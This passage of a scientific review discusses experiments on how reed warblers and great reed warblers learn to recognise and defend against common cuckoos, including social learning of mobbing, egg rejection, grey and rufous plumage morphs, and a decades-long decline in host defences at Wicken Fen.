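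In the English experiments, Davies and Welbergen broadcast mobbing calls around the parrot to test whether warblers would learn to attack a harmless bird. Experienced fairy-wrens do not normally mob honeyeaters, so the young birds had nothing to learn from the group about them. The honeyeater trials therefore show that repeated presentations do not make fairy-wrens aggressive, but leave open whether a young fairy-wren would learn to attack any bird that its group attacked.

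Fairy-wrens therefore provide good evidence that a host can learn from others to recognise a cuckoo. Reed warblers may do the same, but the experiments described so far used wild adults that could have known cuckoos already. Reed warblers also have a stronger reason to adjust to risk, because of sparrowhawks. Welbergen and Davies compared reed warblers' defences at a site with cuckoos and a site without, and Langmore and colleagues cite this as evidence that the birds use local cues to decide whether to mob. Seeing its neighbours mob a grey bird could both teach a warbler that such birds are enemies and warn it that one is nearby.

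### Neighbours and egg rejection

Social information could also affect the host's second line of defence, egg rejection. In earlier experiments at Wicken Fen, seeing a cuckoo at their nest made reed warblers reject more eggs when cuckoos were laying in about 20% of nests, but not when they were laying in fewer than 5%. Thorogood and Davies suspected that this was because warblers get more warnings from neighbours when cuckoos are common.

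They tested the idea in 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos laid in just over 5% of nests. In the main experiment, each of 82 focal pairs met one wooden dummy at its own nest and another on a neighbour's territory, at least two hours apart. About half the pairs met the dummy at their own nest first. The researchers left that dummy in place for ten minutes after the first warbler approached. They put the other dummy less than 40 metres away and played recorded mobbing calls beside it for ten minutes. The neighbours joined in, hopping about near their nest.

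The researchers did all this on the day when the female laid her fourth egg, usually her last. Straight after the presentation at the focal pair's nest, they used a felt-tip pen to draw forty small brown spots on one of the eggs. They came back three days later to see whether the pair had thrown out an egg or deserted the nest. Pairs had one of four combinations of dummies:

| Neighbour's territory | Own nest | Information about cuckoos | Egg rejection |
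|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | Social and personal | Raised |
| Cuckoo | Parrot | Social only | Not clearly raised |
| Parrot | Cuckoo | Personal only | Not clearly raised |
| Parrot | Parrot | None | Baseline |

Fourteen of the 82 pairs rejected at least one egg. Eleven rejected only the spotted egg, one rejected the spotted egg and one of its own, and two each rejected one of their own instead. Rejection varied significantly between the four groups. It was highest among pairs that had seen a cuckoo in both places, the only group that differed significantly from the pairs that had seen only parrots.

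The researchers played mobbing calls next door in every group, so the calls alone cannot have caused the difference. Pairs that heard the calls around a parrot next door and saw a cuckoo at their own nest did not clearly reject more eggs, so it evidently mattered that the alarm next door was about a cuckoo.

However, the pairs that rejected most eggs were also the only ones to have seen a cuckoo twice. Thorogood and Davies therefore ran a second experiment with 32 new pairs, in which every pair saw a cuckoo twice and a parrot once. One group saw a cuckoo next door, then a cuckoo and a parrot at its own nest. The other saw the parrot next door and the cuckoo twice at its own nest. Eight pairs rejected eggs, and rejection was again higher in the group with a cuckoo next door (*p* = 0.034), so a second sighting at the nest did not have the same effect as a sighting next door.

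Only 22 of the 114 pairs in the two experiments rejected an egg. The larger experiment had about 20 pairs in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect from one kind of information alone. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds together had a much larger effect than either alone.

It is also unclear how much the neighbours' alarm contributed beyond bringing the focal pair to look. A warbler that went next door both heard the alarm and saw the cuckoo. Seeing a cuckoo in two places might suggest to it that one is hunting for nests across the whole area, whatever the neighbours do. To separate these effects, researchers would have to let warblers see a cuckoo next door without the alarm, which would be difficult because, as Thorogood and Davies noted, the birds would not visit the neighbour's territory without the calls.

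### Why one kind of evidence may not be enough

A reed warbler that sees what looks like a cuckoo at its nest still has reason to doubt that its clutch contains a cuckoo egg. The bird might have been a hawk, and female cuckoos sometimes only inspect a nest, or remove an egg without laying one. Alarm from neighbours may mean that the warbler's nest is in the territory of a laying cuckoo, but she does not use every nest there. A warbler that gets both signals has evidence that a cuckoo is active in the area and that she has found its nest.

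A threshold for rejection could explain this. Davies estimated that rejection benefits hosts only when the chance of a cuckoo egg is above about 19%. At Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014, the chance before any warning was about 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that a sighting at the nest triples the odds of a cuckoo egg, and that an alarm next door independently triples them too. Either one would raise the chance to about 14%, still below the threshold. Both together would multiply the odds by nine, raising the chance to about 32%. Where cuckoos use 20% of nests, the chance is already close to the threshold, and a sighting alone would raise it well above. This matches the earlier finding that the sight of a cuckoo mattered only when cuckoos were common.

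Reed warblers seem to add what they see at their neighbours' nest to what they see at their own. Some animals do not combine information in this way. The University of Cambridge gave the example of fish that ignore where the rest of their shoal is feeding if they already know of some food, even when their own source is poorer.

Either adjusted risk or learned recognition could produce this result, so it does not show which occurs in reed warblers. Thorogood and Davies suggested that an alarm at a neighbouring nest might make a warbler more certain that the hawk-like birds in the area are cuckoos, or might help an inexperienced one to tell cuckoos from other intruders. The order of the two presentations made no detectable difference. This would be expected if warblers simply add up the evidence, but it could also happen if a bird learns from its neighbours what a cuckoo is and then reinterprets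 what it saw earlier at its own nest.

The experiment did show that the warblers were doing more than copying. After watching their neighbours mob, they responded by rejecting eggs, including some pairs that did not mob the cuckoo at their own nest. Tests that measure only copied behaviour can therefore miss some of what one bird learns from another.

### Why cuckoos benefit from secrecy

If these results hold in nature, a cuckoo has two reasons to avoid being seen. The owners of the nest may mob her, and their calls may alert the neighbours. A female defends a laying territory and lays there for about two months, so she will often want to use the neighbours' nests later. Neighbours that have seen her next door are more likely to mob her and, if they also see her at their own nest, to reject her egg.

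The female cuckoo cannot judge that danger from how a pair behaves towards her, because pairs that mobbed were no more likely to reject an egg than pairs that did not. But she can stay hidden and lay quickly. Thorogood and Davies argued that this explains why cuckoos are so secretive. Mobbing would also be a better deterrent where nests are close together, because more pairs hear the alarm.

An alarm next door did not clearly increase egg rejection unless the pair also saw a cuckoo at its own nest. As far as egg rejection is concerned, a cuckoo that has caused an alarm at one nest could therefore still lay safely at the next if she stays out of sight there. Keeping the neighbours unaware mainly protects her in case they see her later, and only if they would otherwise remember the alarm until she comes to lay. The researchers painted the egg on the same day that a pair met the dummy at its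 own nest, and checked it three days later. They did not test whether an alarm still mattered weeks afterwards.

### Real cuckoos on film

A dummy that sits on a nest for ten minutes is a poor imitation of a real cuckoo. In *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, Štětková, Šulc and colleagues (2023) point out that real visits never last longer than a minute. They used video recordings of 70 great reed warbler nests to test whether owners that had seen a cuckoo at the nest were more likely to reject her egg. Owners that had seen a cuckoo there, even repeatedly, were no more likely to do so. Rejection depended instead on how closely the background colour of the cuckoo's egg matched that of the hosts' own eggs.

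The researchers suggested that seeing a cuckoo is unreliable evidence because many visits do not end in laying. Thorogood and Davies had given the same reason for the weak effect of personal information in reed warblers. Neither study found that the sight of a cuckoo at the nest was enough to increase rejection.

The film study, however, compared pairs that had seen a cuckoo at their nest with pairs that had not. It did not compare pairs whose neighbours had or had not raised an alarm, so it cannot show whether a sighting combined with a neighbour's alarm would have increased rejection. It does make it harder to argue that a sighting is enough to cause rejection where cuckoos are common. Cuckoos must have visited often for the team to film so many nests, and the neighbours had probably seen some of them too. If great reed warblers added up evidence as reed warblers seem to, some of those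 sightings should have led to rejection.

A difference between the species could explain why they did not. Great reed warblers reject foreign eggs more often than reed warblers do, which suggests that they rely more on the egg itself. A bird that can recognise a poor copy by its colour has less need to know whether a cuckoo has visited. Reed warblers make more mistakes with eggs, so other evidence may be more useful to them.

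Differences in method could also explain some of the contrast. Thorogood and Davies drew the same pattern of spots on every experimental egg, which kept the quality of the disguise roughly constant and made it easier to detect an effect of what the birds had seen. Real cuckoo eggs vary in how well they match, which could hide a small effect of seeing the cuckoo. A wooden cuckoo on the nest rim for ten minutes is also a much stronger signal than a brief visit, so the English experiments may have exaggerated what warblers learn from real cuckoos. But the researchers in the film study did not control which pairs saw a cuckoo, and pairs that noticed her may have differed in other ways from pairs that did not.

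Films of reed warblers could help to separate these explanations, but Štětková and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had used them. In that study, researchers filmed 13 nests and suggested that the sight of a cuckoo did prompt rejection. The sample was very small, the cameras did not run continuously and so may have missed some visits, and the researchers did not take into account how well the cuckoo eggs matched the hosts' own. A better test would film reed warbler nests continuously and also record when the neighbours raised an alarm.

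Štětková and colleagues concluded that being seen at the nest may harm a cuckoo's chances less than biologists had thought. This seems right about egg rejection by great reed warblers, though a cuckoo that they catch at the nest still risks a violent attack. Experiments give good evidence that reed warblers mob more after an alarm at a neighbouring nest. The evidence that such alarms also affect egg rejection is weaker, because it comes from a few rejections in trials with dummies.

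## Experiments with grey and rufous cuckoos

Davies and Welbergen showed that reed warblers mob cuckoos more after watching their neighbours mob one. They used only one kind of cuckoo, so they could not tell whether the warblers would also become warier of a cuckoo of a different colour. Rose Thorogood and Nick Davies tested this in England with grey and rufous dummies, and published the results in *Science* in 2012 as *Cuckoos Combat Socially Transmitted Defenses of Reed Warbler Hosts with a Plumage Polymorphism*.

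### What reed warblers learned about each colour

The researchers placed grey or rufous dummy cuckoos at nests next to the focal pair's, where the neighbours mobbed them. The University of Cambridge described this as manipulating the local frequency of each morph, because a pair that has just seen a rufous cuckoo next door has reason to think rufous cuckoos are in the area. To find out how watching the neighbours had changed the focal pair's mobbing, the researchers measured it at the pair's own nest with a grey cuckoo, a rufous cuckoo and a sparrowhawk. According to Trnka and Grim, they left two hours between dummies.

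Warbler pairs increased their mobbing only towards the cuckoo morph, grey or rufous, that they had watched their neighbours mob. They did not become more aggressive towards the other morph, nor did they mob the sparrowhawk more.

Using both colours in both places rules out some simpler explanations. If the commotion next door had made the warblers more excitable, they should have mobbed everything more. If grey cuckoos were easier to learn about, a rufous cuckoo next door should have had little effect. The warblers also became bolder towards grey cuckoos but not towards the sparrowhawks that grey cuckoos resemble, which matters because a warbler that learned to attack all grey, barred birds would soon be in danger.

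The result also counts against the simplest form of adjusted risk, in which a warbler learns only that some cuckoo is nearby and becomes warier of both morphs. These warblers must have learned something about the particular kind of bird in the neighbouring territory.

However, a narrower form of adjusted risk would still fit the results. A warbler that knows both morphs might conclude from the alarm that a grey female is looking for nests in the area. It would then be more likely to expect a grey cuckoo at its own nest, but no more likely to expect a rufous one. To rule this out, researchers could test the same pairs weeks later, when the original alarm is a poor guide to which cuckoos are still around. They could also test birds that had never met a cuckoo, as Feeney and Langmore did with fairy-wrens. A rufous female would escape the extra mobbing under either explanation, but her advantage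 over grey females would last longer if warblers remember what a cuckoo looks like than if they only keep track of which cuckoos are nearby.

Fairy-wrens that knew one species of bronze-cuckoo also mobbed another, but reed warblers that had just learned about one colour of cuckoo did not apply that learning to the other colour of the same species. The two bronze-cuckoo species look similar, whereas grey and rufous cuckoos look different, at least to human eyes. How far a host generalises probably depends on how different the new bird looks, but nobody has tested reed warblers with a graded series of colours between grey and rufous.

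Reed warblers do mob some rufous cuckoos without having recently watched neighbours do so. Trnka and Grim took figures from the English study for a later comparison, in which 50% of pairs mobbed a grey dummy and 38% a rufous one. The figures do not show whether any of the pairs had already watched neighbours mob a rufous dummy. If most had not, 38% is surprisingly high, because Thorogood and Davies knew of only one rufous female in each of two years out of about 20, so hardly any of these warblers can have met one before. Some may have applied part of what they knew about grey cuckoos, or mobbed any large, unfamiliar bird on the nest. The experiment therefore shows that the *extra* mobbing after a neighbour's alarm is specific to one colour, but not that warblers fail to respond to the other.

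### From narrow learning to a rare-morph advantage

Thorogood and Davies argued that this social learning helps whichever morph is rarer. Where most female cuckoos are grey, warblers mostly see their neighbours mob grey ones, which makes them more likely to mob grey cuckoos but no more likely to mob rufous ones. A rufous female should then meet less resistance, lay in more nests and leave more young. If her daughters tend to inherit her colour, rufous females will become more common, neighbours will raise the alarm about them more often, and their advantage will shrink.

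Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, or apostatic selection when it comes from enemies that focus on the common form. A plainer term is rare-morph advantage, meaning that a morph does better the rarer it is. This can keep two morphs in a population, because each one recovers when it becomes scarce. If rufous females had a fixed advantage because hosts always mobbed them less, they would keep gaining however common they became and eventually replace the grey ones. In the 2012 experiment, the extra mobbing depended on which dummy the neighbours had attacked, so neither colour had a fixed advantage in that respect.

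Thorogood and Davies measured mobbing but did not test whether rufous females lay more eggs than grey females where grey ones are common. The argument that they do relies on the correlation between mobbing and fewer cuckoo eggs, which in England held only at high-risk sites.

In a commentary on the paper, quoted by 10,000 Birds, Johanna Mappes and Leena Lindström asked how many warblers would have to learn to tell cuckoos from hawks, and pass this on, to maintain both morphs. They also wondered why individual warblers differed so much in their willingness to take risks. If many pairs never mob, or mob whatever their neighbours do, the rare morph gains little when other pairs learn to recognise only the common one. Mappes and Lindström also noted that rufous females had remained rare in Britain despite their supposed advantage. Evidence from films and genes may help to explain why.

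Another difficulty is that warnings don't travel far. Mobbing usually attracts only the pairs next door, and a female cuckoo tends to lay within one area. If a rufous female had an area to herself, all current alarms there would be about a rufous cuckoo. Her colour would protect her at first, but the warblers around her would soon learn to recognise it, however rare rufous females were elsewhere. She would keep an advantage only if she shared the area with grey females, or if many warblers still remembered grey cuckoos from earlier years. At most about half of adult reed warblers survive to the next season, which limits how much of that memory remains in the population.

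Moskát, Hauber and colleagues (2020), in *Female-female aggression and male responses to the two colour morphs*, note that the laying areas of different female cuckoos sometimes partly overlap. They add that some researchers consider the females strictly territorial, while others consider them not territorial at all. More overlap would strengthen the argument for a rare-morph advantage. But the English site has so few rufous females that most reed warbler pairs there probably never have both a grey and a rufous female within reach of their nest.

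### Great reed warblers at two sites

Thorogood and Davies changed what warblers saw, whereas other researchers have used natural differences in how common the two morphs are. If warblers learn mostly about the common morph, they should be more aggressive towards grey cuckoos where grey females are more common, and towards rufous cuckoos where rufous females are more common.

Marcel Honza and his colleagues published the earliest experiment of this kind in 2006. They tested great reed warblers at Lužice in the Czech Republic, where about 10% of female cuckoos were rufous, and at Apaj in Hungary, where about 60% were. They showed the warblers a grey cuckoo, a rufous cuckoo and a harmless feral pigeon, one at a time.

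At Apaj, warblers responded more strongly to both cuckoo dummies than to the pigeon dummy, and they distinguished the rufous cuckoo from the pigeon better than they distinguished the grey cuckoo from it. At Lužice, warblers' responses to the three dummies did not differ significantly. After adjusting for the birds' general aggression, the researchers found that warblers at Apaj were more aggressive towards rufous cuckoos than those at Lužice, but about equally aggressive towards grey ones.

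Warblers at Apaj responded more strongly to rufous cuckoos, as a rare-morph advantage would predict, since rufous females were six times as large a share of the population there as at Lužice. Their response to grey cuckoos is harder to explain. Grey females made up 90% of females at Lužice and only 40% at Apaj, so warblers at Apaj might be expected to mob them less. Warblers learn from encounters, so the number of grey females they meet may matter more than the share of females that are grey. Cuckoos lay in about half of great reed warbler nests at Apaj, so warblers there may meet as many grey females as warblers at Lužice do, even though grey is the less common colour.

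Trnka and Grim pointed out that the warblers did not clearly attack one morph more than the other at either site. They suspected that the method was too coarse to detect a difference. Honza and his colleagues had recorded only whether a pair struck the dummy, so a pair that struck once counted the same as one that struck 30 times.

### Side by side in Slovakia

Trnka and Grim therefore counted physical attacks on stuffed birds. They worked at fishponds in south-western Slovakia in 2011 and 2012, using a grey female cuckoo, a rufous female cuckoo, a male sparrowhawk, a female kestrel and a turtle dove. They chose the sex of each bird of prey that best matched the corresponding cuckoo in size and colour.

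As in the earlier experiment on eye colour at the same ponds, the researchers set two dummies side by side near the nest and counted the strikes on each for a minute. They ran 126 trials at 93 nests, all in the morning. The first trial at each nest took place on the first day of incubation, and at 33 nests they ran a second trial the next day with a different combination of dummies.

Presenting the dummies side by side suits great reed warblers, which attack almost anything. They might hit two dummies equally hard if they met one after the other, but with both present they have to choose which to attack. The short trial also helps, because the warblers lose interest in a dummy after a while. When Trnka and Grim reduced their counts of blows to whether each dummy had been hit, most of the differences disappeared, which supports their criticism of the earlier study.

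Nearly all pairs attacked a cuckoo or a bird of prey more than the dove beside it. When a grey and a rufous cuckoo were side by side, 13 of 18 pairs struck the grey one more, and it received 76% of the blows. Grey females outnumbered rufous ones at the ponds by 5 to 3 in 2012, so the warblers attacked the common morph more, as the hypothesis predicts.

Trnka and Grim subtracted the warblers' aggression towards the dove from their aggression towards each cuckoo, to estimate how much of the aggression was specific to cuckoos. By this measure, the warblers were about 1.7 times as aggressive towards grey cuckoos as towards rufous ones. Grey females were also about 1.7 times as common as rufous females. Trnka and Grim suggested that hosts respond to each morph in proportion to how often they meet it.

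This close match is probably a coincidence. The morph ratio comes from eight birds, and if one of the grey females had been rufous, it would have been 1 to 1. If the eight were a random sample of a larger population, the true share of grey females could be anywhere between about a quarter and nine-tenths. The aggression ratio also depends on how one calculates it. Trnka and Grim put it at about 1.3 to 1 without the correction for the dove, and the blows in the side-by-side trials give about 3 to 1. The idea of a rare-morph advantage requires only that hosts treat the common morph worse, so the two ratios don't need to match exactly.

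The experiment is evidence that these warblers attack grey cuckoos more than rufous ones, but it is weaker evidence that they do so *because* grey cuckoos are more common, since the researchers did not change what the birds had experienced. The warblers may have learned from neighbours or from their own encounters, or they may respond more strongly to grey plumage for some other reason. Trnka and Grim recommended testing the same population again after the ratio of grey to rufous cuckoos had changed, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

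It is also unclear how much a rufous female would gain from her colour. A real cuckoo normally comes to a nest alone, so the warblers would have no grey cuckoo beside her to attack instead. Trnka and Grim's statistical estimates, which combine trials with different partners, are about 27 blows a minute for a grey cuckoo and 21 for a rufous one. A rufous female would therefore still be in danger, and the cuckoo found dead beneath a warbler's nest at this site was a rufous female.

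### Whether rufous cuckoos resemble kestrels

The rufous plumage could protect a cuckoo even if it were not rare. According to the kestrel-mimicry hypothesis, rufous females gain from looking like kestrels, much as grey ones gain from looking like sparrowhawks. Both disguises might persist because each works better in certain places. Looking like a kestrel might work better in open country with many kestrels, for example. Biologists had discussed the idea since the 1950s, but Trnka and Grim were the first to test it by experiment.

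The great reed warblers clearly distinguished grey cuckoos from sparrowhawks but did not clearly distinguish rufous cuckoos from kestrels. Of the 20 pairs that saw a rufous cuckoo beside a kestrel, 70% struck the kestrel more often than the cuckoo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

Warblers may have attacked rufous cuckoos less readily than grey ones because rufous cuckoos look more like kestrels than grey cuckoos look like sparrowhawks. Trnka and Grim thought it more likely that warblers had had more practice with grey cuckoos, because grey females were more common. They also considered whether the danger from each bird of prey mattered. Sparrowhawks mainly eat birds, while kestrels mainly eat voles, so mistaking a kestrel for a cuckoo is less dangerous than mistaking a sparrowhawk for one. But if that risk were decisive, warblers should have attacked rufous cuckoos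 more readily, not less.

The warblers treated the cuckoo and the kestrel alike, but they may have known which was which and attacked both because neither was welcome near the nest. Even if they did confuse the two, this would not have protected the cuckoo. Batesian mimicry works only if others keep away from the mimicked species, and these warblers attacked kestrels vigorously.

A later experiment tested birds that do fear kestrels. Trnka, Trnka and Grim (2015), in *Do rufous common cuckoo females indeed mimic a predator?*, presented dummies to house sparrows and tree sparrows, which are unsuitable cuckoo hosts. The sparrows feared grey cuckoos, sparrowhawks and kestrels but ignored rufous cuckoos and collared doves.

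The researchers rejected the kestrel-mimicry hypothesis because of this result. They noted that kestrels lack the yellow eye and barred underparts that small birds use to recognise a cuckoo. They also noted that rufous females look strikingly like cuckoo fledglings, and suggested that the rufous morph may simply have kept its juvenile colour into adulthood.

The sparrow experiment tests mimicry better than the one with great reed warblers, because the sparrows reacted to kestrels with fear. Its results suggest that the rufous female has no obvious disguise, and apparently lacks the protection that grey females get from looking like a hawk. Any advantage she has must then come from something else. Hosts might fail to recognise her because she is rare, or they might pay no more attention to her than the sparrows did. York's review, *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites*,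 adds that hosts that attack hawks might spare a cuckoo that does not look like one. Among such hosts, rufous females would have an advantage even if they were common.

### Comparing four sites

Trnka and Grim compare their results with those from England, the Czech Republic and Hungary in a table, *Overview of experimental studies of plumage polymorphism in cuckoos*, and the main figures are below. The hosts were reed warblers in England and great reed warblers at the other three sites.

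| Site | Grey / rufous share of females | Birds of prey present | What the researchers measured | Response to grey | Response to rufous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 99% / 1% | Sparrowhawk, kestrel | Pairs that gave mobbing calls | 50% | 38% |
| Czech Republic | 90% / 10% | Sparrowhawk | Pairs that gave mobbing calls | 65% | 79% |
| | | | Pairs that struck the dummy | 17% | 21% |
| Slovakia | 60% / 40% | Kestrel | Share of all blows, dummies side by side | 76% | 24% |
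| Hungary | 40% / 60% | Kestrel | Pairs that gave mobbing calls | 93% | 97% |
| | | | Pairs that struck the dummy | 50% | 73% |

Warblers responded more to the common morph in England, Slovakia and Hungary. In the Czech Republic, they responded slightly more to rufous cuckoos, although nine out of ten females there were grey. Trnka and Grim suggested that Czech warblers had little reason to learn about either morph because cuckoos laid in relatively few nests, or that the yes-or-no scoring had produced a misleading result. Either explanation may be right, but the Hungarian figures, which they counted as support, came from the same scoring.

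Moskát and colleagues later wrote that rufous cuckoos received less aggression than grey ones at sites where grey ones were common, citing Honza's Czech study and the Slovak one. The Czech results do not support this. Rufous cuckoos received more aggression than grey ones there, though the difference was not significant.

Four sites are too few to establish a pattern. If chance alone decided which morph provoked the stronger response, the common morph would do so at three or more of the four sites about 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). The response to rufous cuckoos, relative to grey ones, also does not rise steadily with the proportion of cuckoos that are rufous. It was about three-quarters of the response to grey cuckoos in England, about 1.2 times in the Czech Republic, about a third in Slovakia, and between 1.0 and 1.5 times in Hungary, depending on the measure.

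Some of this irregularity comes from the methods. The Slovak percentages add up to 100 because they divide the blows between two dummies, whereas the other figures count pairs and can both be high. The sites also differed in the number of cuckoos and the birds of prey present, and the English host is a smaller, more timid species. Any of these differences could affect aggression. Trnka and Grim estimated the English morph ratio by assuming about ten female cuckoos a year for 20 years, of which two were rufous.

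The presence of birds of prey does not explain the results any better. Warblers responded more to grey cuckoos at one of the two sites with sparrowhawks and more to rufous cuckoos at the other. The two sites without sparrowhawks were split in the same way. Trnka and Grim concluded that the frequency of the morphs matters more than the frequency of the birds they supposedly mimic. The table is consistent with their conclusion but could not establish it.

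They also warned that today's morph ratios may reflect past conditions. Even if aggression matched morph frequency perfectly, it would be unclear which caused the other, because hosts respond to the cuckoos they meet and their responses affect which cuckoos breed successfully. The 2012 experiment is stronger evidence of causation because Thorogood and Davies controlled which morph the neighbours mobbed, so they could attribute the change in behaviour to what the warblers had seen.

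### What dummies can measure

All these experiments used dummies, which let researchers present two birds that differ mainly in colour, in the same place and for the same length of time, and decide at random which pair of warblers sees which dummy. If the warblers then respond differently, the colour is probably the reason. The dummy's material seems to matter little, since Thorogood and Davies report in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* that reed warblers responded alike to stuffed and wooden cuckoos.

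Experiments that use too few dummies can give misleading results about colour. Moskát and colleagues had only one grey dummy, so the effect of some other feature of that specimen could be mistaken for an effect of its colour. Trnka and Grim reduced this problem by using two to four specimens of each kind. Moskát and colleagues also found that live rufous females in Hungary ranged from brown to bright orange-red, but they chose orange-red dummies because people could see them most easily in the field. Such bright dummies may exaggerate the difference between the morphs. A warbler that failed to connect an orange-red cuckoo with a grey one might do better with a dull brown female.

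The dummies' stillness may also affect the results. Trnka and Grim noticed that warblers seemed to attack harder after their blows had tilted a dummy, and they discarded four trials in which one had moved. If a small change of posture affects the response, a live bird's movements may too. York suggested that bars might be conspicuous on a still bird but hard to see on a moving one. In that case, a motionless grey cuckoo would look more hawk-like than a real one in flight, and experiments would overstate the difference between grey and rufous. But a live cuckoo combines plumage with a hawk-like shape, flight and call, so a silent dummy might understate the effect of the whole disguise. *Female common cuckoo calls dampen the mobbing intensity of great reed warbler* suggests that it does, because the female's call reduced mobbing.

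Thorogood and Davies acknowledged that showing several dummies to the same pair may make warblers overestimate the risk of parasitism. This could have raised mobbing in their 2012 experiment, but it would not explain why mobbing rose only towards the colour that the neighbours had attacked.

The most serious limitation is that the owners are certain to see a dummy on the nest, whereas a real cuckoo tries to avoid being seen. *Fast and furious*, a study of great reed warblers, used video recordings of 168 visits in which cuckoos laid or removed eggs. The cuckoos avoided mobbing in 62% of cases, but warblers that spotted a cuckoo at the nest almost always attacked it. Dummy experiments measure only what hosts do once they have found the intruder. They leave out its chance of reaching the nest unnoticed, which may differ between the morphs if one is harder to see among reeds.

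A dummy also cannot flee, dodge a blow or come back later, so more mobbing of a grey dummy does not show that grey females lay fewer eggs. Researchers need to watch real cuckoos to find out. Honza, Štětková and colleagues (2024) filmed cuckoos at great reed warbler nests for *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism* and found no significant difference between grey and rufous females in how often they reached the nest.

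## Comparisons across years, places and species

An unfamiliar colour helps a cuckoo only as long as hosts are warier of the familiar one. How long that lasts depends on how quickly a host population becomes wary and how quickly its wariness fades. Experiments lasting a few hours cannot measure this, so biologists have compared one site over many years, sites with and without cuckoos, and the alarm calls of different host species.

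### Three decades at Wicken Fen

Cuckoos became scarce at Wicken Fen while Davies and his colleagues were studying them. Thorogood and Davies reported in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* that cuckoos laid in 24% of reed warbler nests there in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. The number of reed warblers hardly changed. Nobody knows why the cuckoos declined, but the warblers probably did not drive them out, because the warblers' defences weakened over the same period. Thorogood and Davies thought the more likely cause was a shortage of caterpillars, or worse conditions on migration or in Africa.

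In 13 of those years, researchers put a dummy cuckoo at reed warbler nests on the day the clutch was complete. The share of pairs that mobbed it fell from 96% in the 1980s to less than half by 2012.

In three periods, the team added a painted resin egg to each nest to test whether the warblers would reject it. Some eggs looked quite different from the warblers' own, and others were good copies. At some nests, the team showed the warblers a dummy cuckoo before adding a good copy.

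| Years | Different-looking egg rejected | Good copy rejected, no cuckoo shown | Good copy rejected after a dummy cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat lower figures (from 90% to 38% for mobbing and from 61% to 11% for rejection of different-looking eggs), but the decline is steep either way. Most of the fall in egg rejection had happened by 1997, and the later change from 25% to 19% could be due to chance.

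The warblers had not simply become more timid. Their mobbing of dummy jays, which rob nests, and dummy sparrowhawks showed no sign of a fall like the one in mobbing of cuckoos, though the samples are small. Six of 12 pairs mobbed the jay in 1987–88, compared with 5 of 13 in 2002. About a quarter mobbed the sparrowhawk in both the 1980s and 2006–08.

Seeing a dummy cuckoo at the nest also stopped affecting whether warblers rejected eggs. Thorogood and Davies suggested that more and more warblers had no experience of cuckoos and so did not treat the dummy as a threat. But warblers that recognised it as a cuckoo might have behaved the same way, because one sighting is weak evidence of a cuckoo egg when cuckoos are rare.

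This decline also reduces the rare-morph advantage, since a rufous female has less to gain from looking different when fewer than half of pairs mob cuckoos at all.

### Learning or genes

Natural selection could in principle have caused the decline. If some warblers inherit a tendency to mob cuckoos or reject eggs, and these defences have drawbacks, such birds should leave fewer young than others once cuckoos are rare. Thorogood and Davies thought the change was too fast for this. They cited earlier calculations from a genetic model, which indicated that selection alone could not have reduced egg rejection so much between 1985 and 1997.

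A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that rejection is entirely inherited and that rejecters leave 10% fewer young than accepters. That is about the loss Davies estimated for nests without a cuckoo. The ratio of rejecters to accepters would then fall by a tenth in each generation. It was 31 to 11 in 1985–86 and 32 to 94 in 1997, roughly a one-eighth of its earlier value. The number of generations *n* needed for that change is given by

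0.9^*n* ≈ 1/8.3, so *n* ≈ 20.

Even at one generation a year, only about 12 generations had passed. Selection against rejecters would also have been weaker in the early years, when cuckoos were still common enough for rejection to help in some nests. Warblers moving in from places with fewer cuckoos could have sped up the change, since young reed warblers settle an average of 47 km from where they hatched. But reed warblers across Europe differ little genetically, which makes it less likely that newcomers brought very different inherited defences.

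There is also direct evidence that individual warblers change their behaviour. Thorogood and Davies noted that about 30% more pairs mobbed a cuckoo after watching their neighbours do so. They considered this increase similar in size to the long-term change, but the long-term fall was somewhat larger, at about 50 percentage points. Learning from neighbours could still account for much of that fall, because warblers have fewer chances to watch a cuckoo being mobbed when cuckoos are rare.

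To see whether warblers respond to the current level of risk, Thorogood and Davies worked out the share of nests that cuckoos were using during the three days after each pair began to lay. They combined data from several years and fitted a curve of the form

ln(odds that a pair mobs) = *a* + 6.6*r*,

where *r* is the share of nests with cuckoo eggs and *a* is a constant. By this estimate, the odds of mobbing nearly double with each rise of 10 percentage points in parasitism. The result for rejecting different-looking eggs was almost the same.

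The curve does not explain the whole decline. On this curve, a fall in parasitism from 24% to 1% would reduce the odds of mobbing by a factor of about 4.6 (e^(6.6 × 0.23)), but the odds fell from 24 to 1 in the 1980s to less than 1 to 1 in 2012. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because a rate based on three days is imprecise, which tends to flatten such a curve. The rest could reflect a loss of experience. If half of adult warblers survive each year, only about 3% are still alive after five years. A population can therefore lose most of its knowledge of cuckoos within a few years, even if no bird forgets anything, unless young birds keep learning from older ones.

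Another weakness of the curve, which Thorogood and Davies acknowledged, is that it might reflect only differences between years, since parasitism and mobbing were both high in the 1980s and both lower later. In 1985–86 alone, the link between parasitism and egg rejection was weaker and not statistically significant. They could not test mobbing in that period because only 2 of 53 pairs had failed to mob. The long-term decline is well established, but it is less certain that warblers adjust their defences from one week to the next.

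### Mobbing within a single season

Cuckoos lay in fewer nests late in the season, and reed warblers at Wicken Fen rejected fewer different-looking eggs as the season went on. Thorogood and Davies found no such fall in mobbing, which suggests that mobbing does not closely follow the current risk.

Tolman, Campobello and colleagues (2021), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Do Not Fine-Tune Mobbing Defenses During the Breeding Season*, tested one possible reason why parents might not defend their nests less as the risk from cuckoos falls. A pair that loses its brood in July may not have time to try again, as it could in May. Parents might therefore defend late broods more strongly, which could hide the effect of the falling risk.

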